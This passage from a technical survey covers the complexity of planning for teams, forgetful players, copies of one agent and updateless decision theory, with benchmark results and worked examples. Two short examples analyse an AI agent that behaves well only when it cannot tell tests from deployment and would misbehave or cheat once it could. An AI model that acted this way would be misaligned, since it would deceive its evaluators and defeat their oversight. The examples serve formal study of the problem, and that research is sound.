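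The next table compares both methods with FB-HSVI, an earlier solver that applies heuristic search to occupancy states. Koops and colleagues' policies come from their high-quality settings, and the upper bounds are the best they report. Peralez and colleagues allowed one hour per run and report the best of three runs. In the Mars problem, two rovers carry out experiments at several sites.

| Problem | Steps | FB-HSVI | Koops et al. | Peralez et al. | Upper bound |
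|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 170.9 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
| Box Pushing | 20 | 458.1 | 475.0 | 470.4 | 476.4 |
| Box Pushing | 100 | – | 2,433.5 | 2,366.2 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars | 100 | 249.9 | 234.1 | 255.2 | 265.7 |

Limited memory with A* gives the best result on Box Pushing, and sequential planning does on Mars, even though a coarser merging of histories raised Koops and colleagues' result there to 244.0. On the tiger problem, all three solvers reach the same value, but the upper bound is 21% higher. The policies may still be close to optimal, because the bound assumes the tiger's position is revealed every few steps, a large advantage that makes the bound loose.

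Sequential planning helps most with larger teams. With seven recycling robots and ten steps, it found a policy worth 185.5, compared with 85.1 and 91.1 for two standard learning methods. The version that chooses all rules at once ran out of time even with two steps.

Its results for large teams can still be far from optimal. With five agents in the tiger problem, it found a policy worth 3.84 over four steps but only −5.43 over eight. The team could forget everything after the fourth step and play the four-step policy again, which would earn about 7.7. The algorithm did not find this policy, although it did better than the learning methods.

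Work from 2025 and 2026 raises the question of how much these benchmarks show. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* reports that agents do well on Box Pushing and Mars without any memory, whereas the much smaller tiger problem requires memory. Near-optimal results on the two larger problems are therefore weak evidence that a solver can handle long histories. The paper's algorithm gives each agent a fixed number of memory states and runs in time polynomial in that number and the size of the problem. Existing solvers found the best policies faster but relied on windows of three or four observations, which may be too short for other problems.

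*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) proposes a specialized planning method for teams whose actions have predictable effects, such as robots navigating a forest. According to the paper, general solvers often struggle with large problems of this kind.

### Counting interchangeable agents

Even with two actions per agent, a team of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 joint actions. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number taking each action matters. There are 495 ways for eight agents to take action a and four to take action b, and all have the same effect. A model that records only these counts needs 13 entries instead of 4,096. For a fixed number of actions and observations, its size grows polynomially with the number of agents.

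Karabulut and Braun (2026) show in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* that this saving can make planning harder. If the planner also defines policies in terms of counts, a policy maps the team's observation counts to action counts, and there are far more policies even though the model is smaller. With 12 agents and two possible observations, each node of the policy tree has 13 branches instead of two, and 13 possible decisions.

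In Karabulut and Braun's solution, the planner needs to decide only how many agents follow each policy, not which ones. Over two steps, an agent with two actions and two observations has eight possible policies. For 12 agents, this leaves 50,388 possibilities, compared with 8¹², or about 69 billion, if the planner assigns a policy to each agent individually.

| Joint policies for 12 agents | Two steps | Three steps |
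|---|---|---|
| Assigning a policy to each agent by name | 7 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Mapping observation counts to action counts | 4 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^203 |
| Counting how many agents follow each policy | 50,388 | 7 × 10^16 |

Karabulut and Braun prove that the number of counted policies, the computation needed to evaluate one, and the running time of their dynamic programming algorithm all grow polynomially with the number of agents. This holds when the horizon and the numbers of actions, observations and groups of interchangeable agents are fixed. For a single group, the degree of the polynomial is one less than the number of individual policies. With two actions and two observations, the degree rises from 7 for two steps to 127 for three and 32,767 for four.

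Counting therefore helps with many agents but not with many steps. An assignment to 12 agents can be reordered in at most 12! (about 479 million) ways, so counting can reduce the number of joint policies by at most that factor. Karabulut and Braun note that for small teams, the extra bookkeeping can outweigh the benefit.

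## Many copies of one agent sharing one policy

Copies of one program all use the same map from observation histories to actions. This is stricter than being interchangeable, since interchangeable team members can follow different policies, and Karabulut and Braun's method counts how many follow each. Planning remains NEXP-hard when all agents must share one policy. Sharing a policy also affects the reward the team can earn, because copies that receive the same observations have to act alike.

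### A team, a forgetful player and a set of copies

Game theorists often draw a decision problem as a tree whose branches are actions and chance events. An information set is a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart, so a strategy assigns one action, or one lottery over actions, to each information set. A player has perfect recall if, at every information set, the player remembers everything they saw and did on the way there. Otherwise the player has imperfect recall.

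A team whose members share one payoff is equivalent to a single player with imperfect recall. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this by giving all the members' information sets to one coordinator. When the coordinator acts for one member, it has forgotten what it saw when it acted for another. The reverse translation gives each information set of a forgetful player to a separate team member. The paper's games also include an opponent, but the translation works without one.

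In the two-button game, for example, two people might press one button each. One person might instead press twice, forgetting the first press before the second. Or two copies of a program might press once each, one after seeing the label "first" and the other after seeing "second". In all three cases a policy is a table with two entries, and the same table is best.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example. A company installs a recommendation system on many phones, which then run for a day without contacting each other. The company chooses one program, but each phone acts only on its own information.

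The three descriptions coincide if no two copies receive the same observation history in the same run. Each copy then uses its own entry in the map, so the planner can set each copy's action independently of the others.

### Copies that see the same thing

If two copies receive the same observation history in one run, a single policy entry determines what both do. The same information set then occurs twice on one path through the game tree. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, because a single player in this position does not know whether it has already made the current decision. The term also covers copies that act simultaneously, since the tree can place one copy's decision after the other's while keeping the earlier decision hidden.

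Suppose two copies each choose door A or door B, and the reward is 1 if they choose different doors. If they see different labels, the map can send one to each door and earn 1. If they see the same thing, every deterministic map sends both to the same door and earns 0, while a map that has each copy flip its own coin earns 1/2 on average. Randomizing helps here for the same reason it helped the memoryless agent at the locked door.

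Absentmindedness also arises when developers test AI agents in simulations that the agents can't distinguish from real use. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, include such problems in a set of benchmarks. In one of them, an agent earns 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well, and it earns nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Suppose there are always n tests and the agent behaves well with probability g each time. Its expected reward is

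gⁿ(10 − 9g).

With one test, the best g is 5/9, which earns about 2.78. With two tests, the best g is 20/27, or about 0.74, and with nine or more it is 1. An agent that recognized the tests would behave well only during them and earn 10.

### Finding a shared map is still NEXP-hard

If each copy can observe its own number, requiring the copies to share one policy does not restrict what they can do. One can add each agent's number to its observations in any Dec-POMDP. A shared policy can then specify different behavior for agent 1 and agent 2, so it can represent any pair of individual policies. Finding the best shared policy is therefore at least as hard as solving a Dec-POMDP.

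The problem is NEXP-hard even if the copies do not know which agent they are. In the tiling reduction, each agent receives the location of a square and names a tile for it. Both agents' observations can be written in a common format, so that the square (2, 1) looks the same to either agent. There are then two cases:

- If a consistent tiling exists, both agents can answer from it. They use the same map and earn 0.
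- If no consistent tiling exists, every joint policy has a negative expected reward. This includes every joint policy in which the two maps are identical.

Some shared map therefore earns 0 exactly when the board has a consistent tiling. This also holds for randomized shared maps, because the expected reward of a randomized map is an average over deterministic joint policies, all of which have negative expected reward if there is no tiling.

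The argument also works for the five-phase version of the reduction, in which the agents jointly observe the state. A successful agent names the tile for its square and then repeats its location truthfully. Both agents follow this same rule, so the hardness result holds for two unlabelled copies even when they jointly observe the state.

For deterministic shared maps, the problem is NEXP-complete. It is in NEXP because a single table specifying the map serves as the certificate. This upper bound does not automatically extend to randomized maps, because their optimal probabilities may be irrational.

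### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the best-known example of absentmindedness in 1997. A driver passes two identical exits and, on reaching one, cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. In one version, leaving at the first exit earns 1, leaving at the second earns 0, and driving past both earns 2. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected reward is

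(1 − p) · 1 + p(1 − p) · 0 + p² · 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

The best policy is to always continue (p = 1), which earns 2. Always leaving (p = 0) earns 1, but it is a local optimum because the reward falls as p rises from 0. The reward drops to 0.875 at p = 1/4 and does not exceed 1 until p passes 1/2.

Suppose the driver plans always to leave and reconsiders at an exit. Under this plan, that exit must be the first one. Continuing just this once would lead to the second exit, where the driver would leave and earn 0 instead of 1. The driver therefore has no reason to deviate, just as neither player in the two-button game has a reason to stop pressing button 1 if the other keeps pressing it.

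### Taylor's theorem

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proved a theorem relating this kind of reasoning to the best overall policy. It applies to memoryless environments, in which the agent's action depends only on its current observation and the process has a finite expected length. The theorem compares two properties of a policy π.

The policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward, as judged before the process starts.

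For the other property, let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s under π. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a once in state s and following π at every later step. The policy is locally optimal if, for every observation o, each action it sometimes takes after o maximizes

Σₛ N(s) Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states that produce o.

Local optimality describes a causal reasoner who uses the self-indication assumption. A causal reasoner assumes that its choice affects only the present step and its consequences, not how its other copies choose. Under the self-indication assumption, it assigns each possible position a probability proportional to how often it expects to be there. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and doesn't remember any earlier awakening. The assumption gives heads a probability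 of 1/3 on waking, whereas the main rival view keeps it at 1/2.

The driver expects to visit the first exit once and the second p times. At the first exit, continuing is worth 2p and leaving is worth 1. At the second, continuing is worth 2 and leaving is worth 0. The weighted advantage of continuing is therefore

1 · (2p − 1) + p · (2 − 0) = 4p − 1.

This is also the slope of the expected reward 1 − p + 2p².

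| Probability of continuing | Expected reward | Weighted advantage of continuing | Locally optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0 | Yes, because the driver is indifferent |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Taylor's theorem states that every ex ante optimal policy is locally optimal. To see why, suppose a policy shifts a small probability ε from action a to action b after observation o. The chance that this changes two or more actions in one run is of order ε², so for small ε the expected reward changes by about

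ε · Σₛ N(s) [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)].

If the sum is positive, the shift improves the policy, so the original policy was not ex ante optimal.

The converse is false. In the driver's problem, even the worst policy, p = 1/4, is locally optimal in this sense. The condition requires only that no small shift has a positive first-order effect, and some minima also meet this requirement. Tewolde and colleagues proved that a policy is locally optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained maximum.

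In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein proved the main implication for absentminded players. Taylor later expressed it in terms of a POMDP without memory.

### Evidential reasoning

An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence about what its copies do. When it considers a new action, or a new lottery over actions, it assumes that every copy with the same observation makes the same change. In the driver's problem, it compares the values of 1 − p + 2p² for all p and chooses p = 1.

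This reasoner must instead assign each complete run its probability given that the current observation occurs at least once, however often it occurs. What the agent does after an observation cannot affect whether that observation ever occurs, so maximizing expected reward under these beliefs is the same as maximizing the original expected reward with the rest of the map fixed. Under the self-indication assumption, the reasoner would give too much weight to runs with several copies, because its decision already covers all the copies.

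A policy that satisfies the evidential condition is person-by-person optimal when each observation is treated as a team member. The agent can coordinate only copies that see the same thing. If the two copies in the button game see different labels, always pressing button 1 remains stable under evidential reasoning.

Every ex ante optimal policy is stable under evidential reasoning, and every policy that is stable under evidential reasoning is stable under causal reasoning. Neither implication holds in reverse. The two kinds of stability coincide if no observation occurs more than once in a run.

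### Imperfect copies

These results assume that the copies behave exactly alike. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy less directly.

Their starting point is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Causal reasoning normally favours taking both boxes, because the choice comes too late to affect their contents. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be the simulation. If it considers this as likely as being the real agent, taking only the opaque box has an expected advantage of

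0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to a prisoner's dilemma between twins. The second twin chooses twice, without remembering the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If the first twin cooperates with probability p, the second does so on each occasion with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is the same as simulating the first twin three times and following the majority with probability 5/6. Across both occasions there are six simulations and one real decision, so the first twin considers it 6/7 likely that she is in a simulation. Causal reasoning is then stable when p is 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88, with expected rewards of about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 respectively. The policy with p at about 0.88 is optimal ex ante, and the one with p at about 0.36 has the lowest expected reward of any policy.

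An exact model of this kind exists when the dependence is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. For any differentiable dependence, Cooper and colleagues give a more general rule for weighting positions under which every ex ante optimal policy is stable. They also show that if the dependence can be discontinuous, no reasonable theory of self-location works in all cases.

### Complexity when the whole tree is written out

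For a single player with perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that deciding whether some strategy reaches a given reward is NP-hard when recall is imperfect. Tewolde and colleagues showed that the problem is still NP-hard when the tree has depth three and only one information set, meaning that all the copies see the same thing.

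*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) classifies the problem as NP-complete without absentmindedness and as complete for the existential theory of the reals with it. This second class contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution.

The proof turns any polynomial into a game. For example, in the game for 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1, x and y are the player's probabilities of choosing "left" at two information sets. Chance selects one of the four terms, each with probability 1/4. For the term 3x², the player faces the first information set twice and earns 12 for choosing "left" both times, and 0 otherwise. This contributes (1/4) · 12x² = 3x² to the expected reward. The other terms work the same way, so the player's best expected reward is the maximum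 of the polynomial.

Without absentmindedness, no variable appears more than once in a term, so the polynomial is linear in each player probability. Some deterministic strategy is therefore optimal, and a short table is enough to prove that the threshold is attainable. The square in 3x² comes from using the same entry twice, and such terms can make the best probabilities irrational.

Allowing a small error removes this complication, but the problem is still NP-complete. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is true even for some fixed errors below 1/8 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Stable strategies are easier to find, as the next table shows.

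| Task for a single player | Exponentially small error | Polynomially small error |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some strategy reaches a given reward | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a strategy that is stable under evidential reasoning | PLS-complete, for a fixed number of actions per information set | Polynomial time, with the same restriction |
| Find a strategy that is stable under causal reasoning | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

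PLS contains problems that one can solve by repeated local improvements among discrete options, though this may take exponentially many steps. CLS is a smaller class containing problems that one can solve by continuous methods such as following a gradient. Every game has a stable strategy, so the only difficulty is finding one. Finding a stable strategy with a high reward is again NP-hard.

### Why the input format changes the class

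These results are compatible with the NEXP-completeness of team planning because the two measure the input differently. A tree lists every possible run, while a Dec-POMDP lists only the transition, observation and reward tables that generate the runs. In the tiling reduction for a board of side 2^20, the tables describe a process with 84 steps and a moderate number of states, but the tree would need separate branches for about 10^24 pairs of squares.

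A policy has one entry per information set, so it is never longer than the tree. This makes it a short proof relative to the tree, but it is exponentially long relative to the tables.

| Who acts | Tree as input | Probability tables as input, short horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with perfect recall | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| A team, or a forgetful player without absentmindedness | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
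| Copies that share a randomized map and may see the same thing | Complete for the existential theory of the reals | NEXP-hard |

The right-hand column assumes that policies can use the whole observation history. If each copy uses only its current observation, the map from observations to actions is short even compared with the probability tables, and the complexity falls to that of the memoryless policies discussed earlier.

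### Solving larger games

In benchmarks from 2026, local solutions were much easier to find than global ones. Tewolde and colleagues ran Gurobi, a commercial global solver, and several local methods on 61 problems. Gurobi finished on only 28% of them, all with trees of at most 100,000 nodes. Local methods solved some problems with more than 20 million nodes in under half an hour.

The best local methods used regret matching. For each action at each information set, this method keeps a running total of how much more the action would have earned than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. One version reached the best reward found by any method on 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44.3% for ordinary gradient ascent.

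The local methods usually reached the optimum on problems where Gurobi could prove it. But on one random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a strategy with a value of 0.69 before it ran out of time, while no local method did better than 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a game in which the gradient and regret-matching methods all end arbitrarily far below the optimum.

Another approach is to convert the game into one with perfect recall. Carminati and colleagues do this for games without absentmindedness, using a compact graph of what the team jointly knows. If the tree has H nodes and at most b actions per decision, the graph's size is at most proportional to

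H · (b + 1)^(k+1),

where k measures how much the player can forget, or how much the team members' information differs. With three actions and k = 4, the last factor is 1,024. With k = 20, it is about 4 × 10^12. The method therefore works best when the members share most of their information.

Assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, Carminati and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on b.

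Some kinds of forgetting cause no difficulty. For example, a player that forgets only its own past actions can work them out from its strategy if that strategy is deterministic. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, found that reordering decisions can bring other games into this form, which enlarges the class of games that can be solved in polynomial time. Planners can also use general optimization methods because of the link between imperfect-recall games and polynomials, as in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026).

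### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) measures how much a player would gain by remembering everything it once knew. The value of recall is the reward with perfect recall divided by the reward without it. In the example with one test before deployment, remembering the test raises the agent's best reward from 2.78 to 10, so the value of recall is 3.6. For the driver it is 1, because always continuing needs no memory.

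For a single player who acts optimally, forgetting can lower the reward only if the game has absentmindedness or chance events. Without either, a deterministic strategy fixes the whole course of the game in advance, so the player does not need to remember anything.

Both sources can cause large losses. Suppose a player must choose "left" five times and then "right" five times, and its memory resets after each choice. With memory, it earns 1. Without memory, its best policy is to flip a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/1,024. In a game that involves chance, a player sees one of n equally likely symbols and must name it twice, but forgets it after the first answer. Forgetting reduces its best expected reward from 1 to 1/n.

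Computing the value of recall is NP-hard even for a single player. Deciding which memories to restore when only a limited number can be restored is also NP-hard, even with access to a procedure that finds optimal strategies.

More memory never lowers the best reward a single player can get, because the player can ignore it. But it can create new stable strategies that are worse than any stable strategy the player had before. When there are other players, more memory can make everyone worse off. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, a customer tries out an investment bot before trusting it with money. If the bot can't tell the trial from real use, it would have to cheat in both and would probably be caught during the trial, so it cooperates and both sides profit. If it remembers the trial, it would cheat afterwards, so the customer refuses to deal with it at all.

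## What the results mean for agents that choose whole policies

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, concerns agents whose choices have effects in more than one place, for example because copies of them exist or because someone predicts what they will do. In UDT's revised form, the agent finds the best policy, or map from inputs to outputs, as judged before it receives any input. It then gives the output that this policy assigns to its actual input. Each decision therefore requires finding an optimal policy, so the complexity results apply directly.

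### From single outputs to whole maps

Dai's first version, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), chooses one output at a time. The agent is a program S with input X. To evaluate an output Y, it works out what would happen if S returned Y on X, including the effects on every other program that runs S on X. Copies that receive the same input therefore change their choices together, as they do under evidential reasoning.

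Copies of an agent that receive different inputs may fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, each chooses option A or B, and they receive $10 if their choices differ. Copy 1 cannot tell which option is better without knowing what the program does on input 2, and copy 2 has the same problem with input 1. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (Dai, 2010) solves this by having the agent find the best map from inputs to options before it looks up its own input. Two maps tie for best in this example, but copies that run the same deterministic search will choose the same one.

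McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both versions as formulas. Let U(E) be the utility of an outcome E, where an outcome is a complete record of how all the relevant programs run. The first version chooses the output Y with the highest value of

Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the program answers X with Y. The revised version, UDT1.1, chooses the map f with the highest value of

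Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

With 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs, the first version of UDT compares two numbers after each input, while UDT1.1 compares up to 2^20 numbers (about a million) just once.

The formulas define which map to choose, but they don't give an algorithm because they don't specify how to compute M. For environments with known probability tables, the complexity results show how much computation the choice requires.

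### Agents that can wait

An agent with perfect recall often does not need to write down a map at all. Let x be what it observes, y its action and f(x, y) the resulting reward. Then

max_g E[f(x, g(x))] = E[max_y f(x, y)],

where g ranges over all maps from observations to actions. The left side is the reward from choosing a map in advance, and the right side is the reward from waiting for x and then choosing the best action. The two are equal as long as the choice of map affects neither the probability of x nor the reward for a given x and y. For longer problems, the same argument works backwards from the last step.

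In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can compute each action from its current belief, as online planners do, and still match the expected value of the best policy chosen in advance. In the tiger problem with T = 10, it computes ten actions in a run, whereas a full policy specifies 1,023.

Even one of these actions can be PSPACE-hard to compute. Suppose the agent in the quantified-formula game can decline to play, for a reward of −2^(−n)/(2m), where n is the number of variables and m the number of clauses. If the formula is true, the agent can earn 0 by playing. If it is false, playing earns at most −2^(−n)/m, which is worse than declining. The agent should therefore play only if the formula is true, so finding the best first action also decides whether the formula is true.

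Copies that cannot pool their observations face a Dec-POMDP instead, which remains NEXP-hard even though they all run the same program.

### Environments that read the policy

A single agent with a perfect memory can face the same difficulty if someone predicts its behaviour. Suppose a fair coin lands heads or tails, and the agent sees the result and presses button 1 or button 2. A predictor works out which button the agent would have pressed if the coin had landed the other way. The reward depends on both buttons:

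| Button after heads | Button after tails | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 |

In an ordinary environment, the expected reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the action after heads and a part that depends only on the action after tails. The first and last rows would then add up to the same total as the two middle rows. Here the totals are 300 and 0, so the reward can't be split this way. An agent that presses button 1 in both cases gains nothing by changing only its response to heads, even though the coin lands only one way.

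The predictor's simulation of the agent serves as a second team member, so the tiling proof also applies to a single agent. Cooper and colleagues use the same idea when they count a simulation as a place where the agent might be. In the proof, the process draws two squares and shows the agent one. A predictor then runs the agent's policy on the other square and compares the two tiles. The agent can earn 0 exactly when a consistent tiling exists, so finding its best policy is NEXP-hard.

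The next table gives the complexity class for each kind of agent when horizons are short and probability tables are written out. The last two rows are for deterministic maps.

| Agent and environment | Equivalent problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | MDP | P-complete |
| One agent with perfect recall that sees part of the state | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Numbered copies that share every observation at once | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
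| Copies that cannot share observations | Dec-POMDP with a shared map | NEXP-complete |
| One agent, and a predictor that runs its policy on another history | Dec-POMDP with a shared map | NEXP-complete |

A predictor may also react to the entire map. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) considers environments where the probability of each observation can depend on everything the agent would do in any situation. One such environment gives a good outcome to agents that follow one particular map and a terrible outcome to all others. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are about 10^308 maps. An agent that can only test maps one at a time would have to try a large share of them to have a good chance of finding the right one.

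### Choosing single acts is no easier

An agent that chooses one act at a time has to solve the same problem as an agent that chooses a whole policy if it is to earn the same reward. The amount of computation that these results show is needed to search for policies is therefore not a reason to choose acts instead.

Suppose the two-agent tiling process has an extra opening step. Before either agent observes anything, agent 1 can end the process with a reward of −1/(2n⁴) for the team, where n is the side length of the board. Continuing can earn 0 if a consistent tiling exists, but loses at least 1/n⁴ on average if none does. Making this one choice correctly in every case therefore requires deciding whether a consistent tiling exists.

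Choosing individual acts instead of a whole policy takes less computation if the agent accepts a lower ex ante reward. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. A policy of paying earns $45 on average, and a policy of refusing earns nothing. An agent that sees tails and considers only what can still happen will refuse, without having to evaluate what happens after heads. The complexity results do not determine whether it should take heads into account, which is a question for decision theory.

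### Local optima can be expensive and poor

An agent can also save computation by settling for local optimality, where it holds everything else in the policy fixed and improves its response to its own observations. If the other copies or team members follow short, fast programs, the depth-first walk can find a best response with polynomial memory by going through their possible histories one at a time. This lowers the complexity from NEXP to PSPACE. The complexity doesn't fall further in general, because the others may do nothing, which leaves the agent with an arbitrary POMDP.

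A locally optimal policy can also have a much lower reward than the best policy. In the coin example, always pressing button 1 would remain locally optimal even if the reward for always pressing button 2 were a million.

A learning agent may be unable to reach the best policy however long it trains. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents that estimate the value of each action from experience (value-based reinforcement learning) in environments that depend on the agent's policy. They proved that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows it.

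In Newcomb's problem, a value-based learner can earn far less than the best policy would. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with the same probability that the agent's current policy takes only that box. Whatever this probability is, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average than taking one, because the agent's action does not affect the contents. The only ratifiable policy is therefore always to take both, which earns $1,000. Always taking only the opaque box earns $1,000,000, but a value-based learner cannot converge to that policy.

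### Typical cases may be easy

NEXP-hardness is a worst-case result, so some problems with copies or predictors can still be easy. The standard thought experiments about UDT are tiny. In counterfactual mugging, only the response to tails matters, so the agent has two policies to compare.

The same is true of XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite problem that would cost $10,000. A predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $100 if either the house has termites or the owner would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Paying does not affect the termites. An owner who would pay loses $199 on average, and one who would not loses $100. These examples are difficult because people disagree about how to evaluate the few options available.

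Larger problems can also be manageable if they have useful structure, as Box Pushing and many of the imperfect-recall benchmarks do. But success on these problems is weak evidence about environments in which a predictor reacts to many entries of the map at once.

### Restricting how the environment can react

In a series of posts, Diffractor tries to make UDT computable by narrowing the class of environments. The main restriction is that changing the agent's behaviour in one situation changes the probability of each observation by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the policy. One can then describe the environment by listing how much each action influences what happens in every other situation. A further simplification is to record only how actions affect expected utility.

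The table gives Diffractor's rough counts of the numbers needed to describe an environment with a actions, o observations and T steps. The last column is for two actions, two observations and ten steps.

| What the description covers | Numbers needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible dependence on the policy | a^(o^T) · o^(T+1) | About 4 × 10^311 |
| The separate influence of each action on each situation | a · o^(2T+1) | About 4 million |
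| The influence of each action on expected utility | a · o^T | About 2,000 |

Even the smallest description grows exponentially with the number of steps. Diffractor noted that grouping similar situations into a polynomial number of bins would solve this, but knew of no principled way to do so.

The restriction does not make the best actions independent. In one of Diffractor's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting earns 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The probabilities depend on the policy in a simple way, but the expected reward is

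0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The best p is 1/4, which earns 0.5625.

Diffractor's local rule takes the action that would be most worth taking slightly more often. Here, the agent fights if it believes p is below 1/4 and otherwise takes the safe reward. Suppose its beliefs come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones about what the agent will do, and improves those probabilities over time. If the inductor works well, its estimate of p should settle near 1/4, and the agent should fight about a quarter of the time. In general, the rule moves towards a local optimum. Diffractor expects this to be good enough in many large problems but does not prove it.

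Random sampling can help local choices escape a poor optimum. In Gibbs sampling, the agent repeatedly picks one entry of the map and draws a new action for it. Each action's probability is proportional to e^(J/τ), where J is the expected reward of the resulting map and τ is a setting called the temperature. In the coin example with τ = 20, the sampler eventually spends 99.3% of its time at the best map. Reaching that map from "always press 1" takes about 300 draws on average. At τ = 5, the sampler would almost never leave the best map, but reaching it from the same start would take nearly a billion draws. Copies that run the sampler separately must use the same random numbers, or they may act on different maps.

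### Observations that no one can plan for

A policy assigns actions to observations from the environment, but a real agent also learns from its own calculations. Halfway through a task, it might work out that one of its options is riskier than it had thought. Diffractor calls such results unplanned observations, because the agent's table of responses has no entries for them. Adding those entries makes the table much larger, and filling them in takes further calculations, which create new unplanned observations.

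Diffractor therefore sets the goal of doing at least as well as any plan that uses only the observations the agent can plan for. This is a weaker goal than finding the best policy for everything the agent might learn. UDT1.01, a rule for pursuing the weaker goal, adds up an action's expected effects on the future, on earlier events that depended on a prediction of the action, and on situations that could have occurred but did not. A correction term covers cases where the agent's earlier self expects its later self to misjudge the value of an early commitment.

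The rule also specifies which beliefs the agent uses. It evaluates effects on the future with its current beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails evaluates the effect on the heads case with the beliefs it had just before it saw the coin. At that point it knew as much as possible without knowing which case would occur.

An agent that defers to its earlier beliefs may keep acting on early mistakes. Roughly, an action's effects on the start of the process dominate the decision if its influence there is greater than the probability of reaching the current situation. If the influence is 3% and the probability is 1%, the earlier effects would usually matter more. In the environment that demands one exact map, every action has a large influence on the start, so the agent may follow its initial plan forever. Diffractor's stronger form of the restriction rules out such environments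 by limiting the total influence.

UDT1.01 has not become a working algorithm. Its optimality proof needs strong assumptions, and Diffractor could not get it to work by connecting it directly to a logical inductor.

### Choosing a policy before thinking further

The researcher Abram Demski proposed another approach in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses one logical inductor at two stages:

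1. The agent runs the inductor for a short time.
2. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for longer, gives the results to the chosen program and takes the action that comes out.

Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. If the agent chooses its policy before it can compute the digit, paying looks best, since the digit seems equally likely to be odd or even. The agent then still pays after computing the digit.

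The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing time than the agent. An ordinary agent could compute what the predictor will do and then take both boxes, but the predictor would predict this and leave the opaque box empty. If the agent selects its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the selection, the best policy is to take only the opaque box.

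The result depends on how long the agent thinks before choosing. If it thinks too long, it learns facts it was supposed to choose its policy without knowing. If it stops too soon, its beliefs may be unreasonable. Demski gives no general way to decide when it should stop.

An agent that considers too many policies too early will tend to choose one that it overrates. For example, if 1,000 policies are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 on average. Demski proposes adding candidates slowly enough for the inductor to detect and correct this bias.

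Many useful policies in Demski's examples are short programs, such as "take the action with the highest expected utility". If the environment's probability tables are known, restricting the search to short, fast programs puts the problem in NP^PP, like the search for small POMDP policies. This also holds for teams, and when predictors run the program a few times. But the best short program may have lower expected utility than the best unrestricted policy. For example, a consistent tiling of a trillion squares may have no short description.

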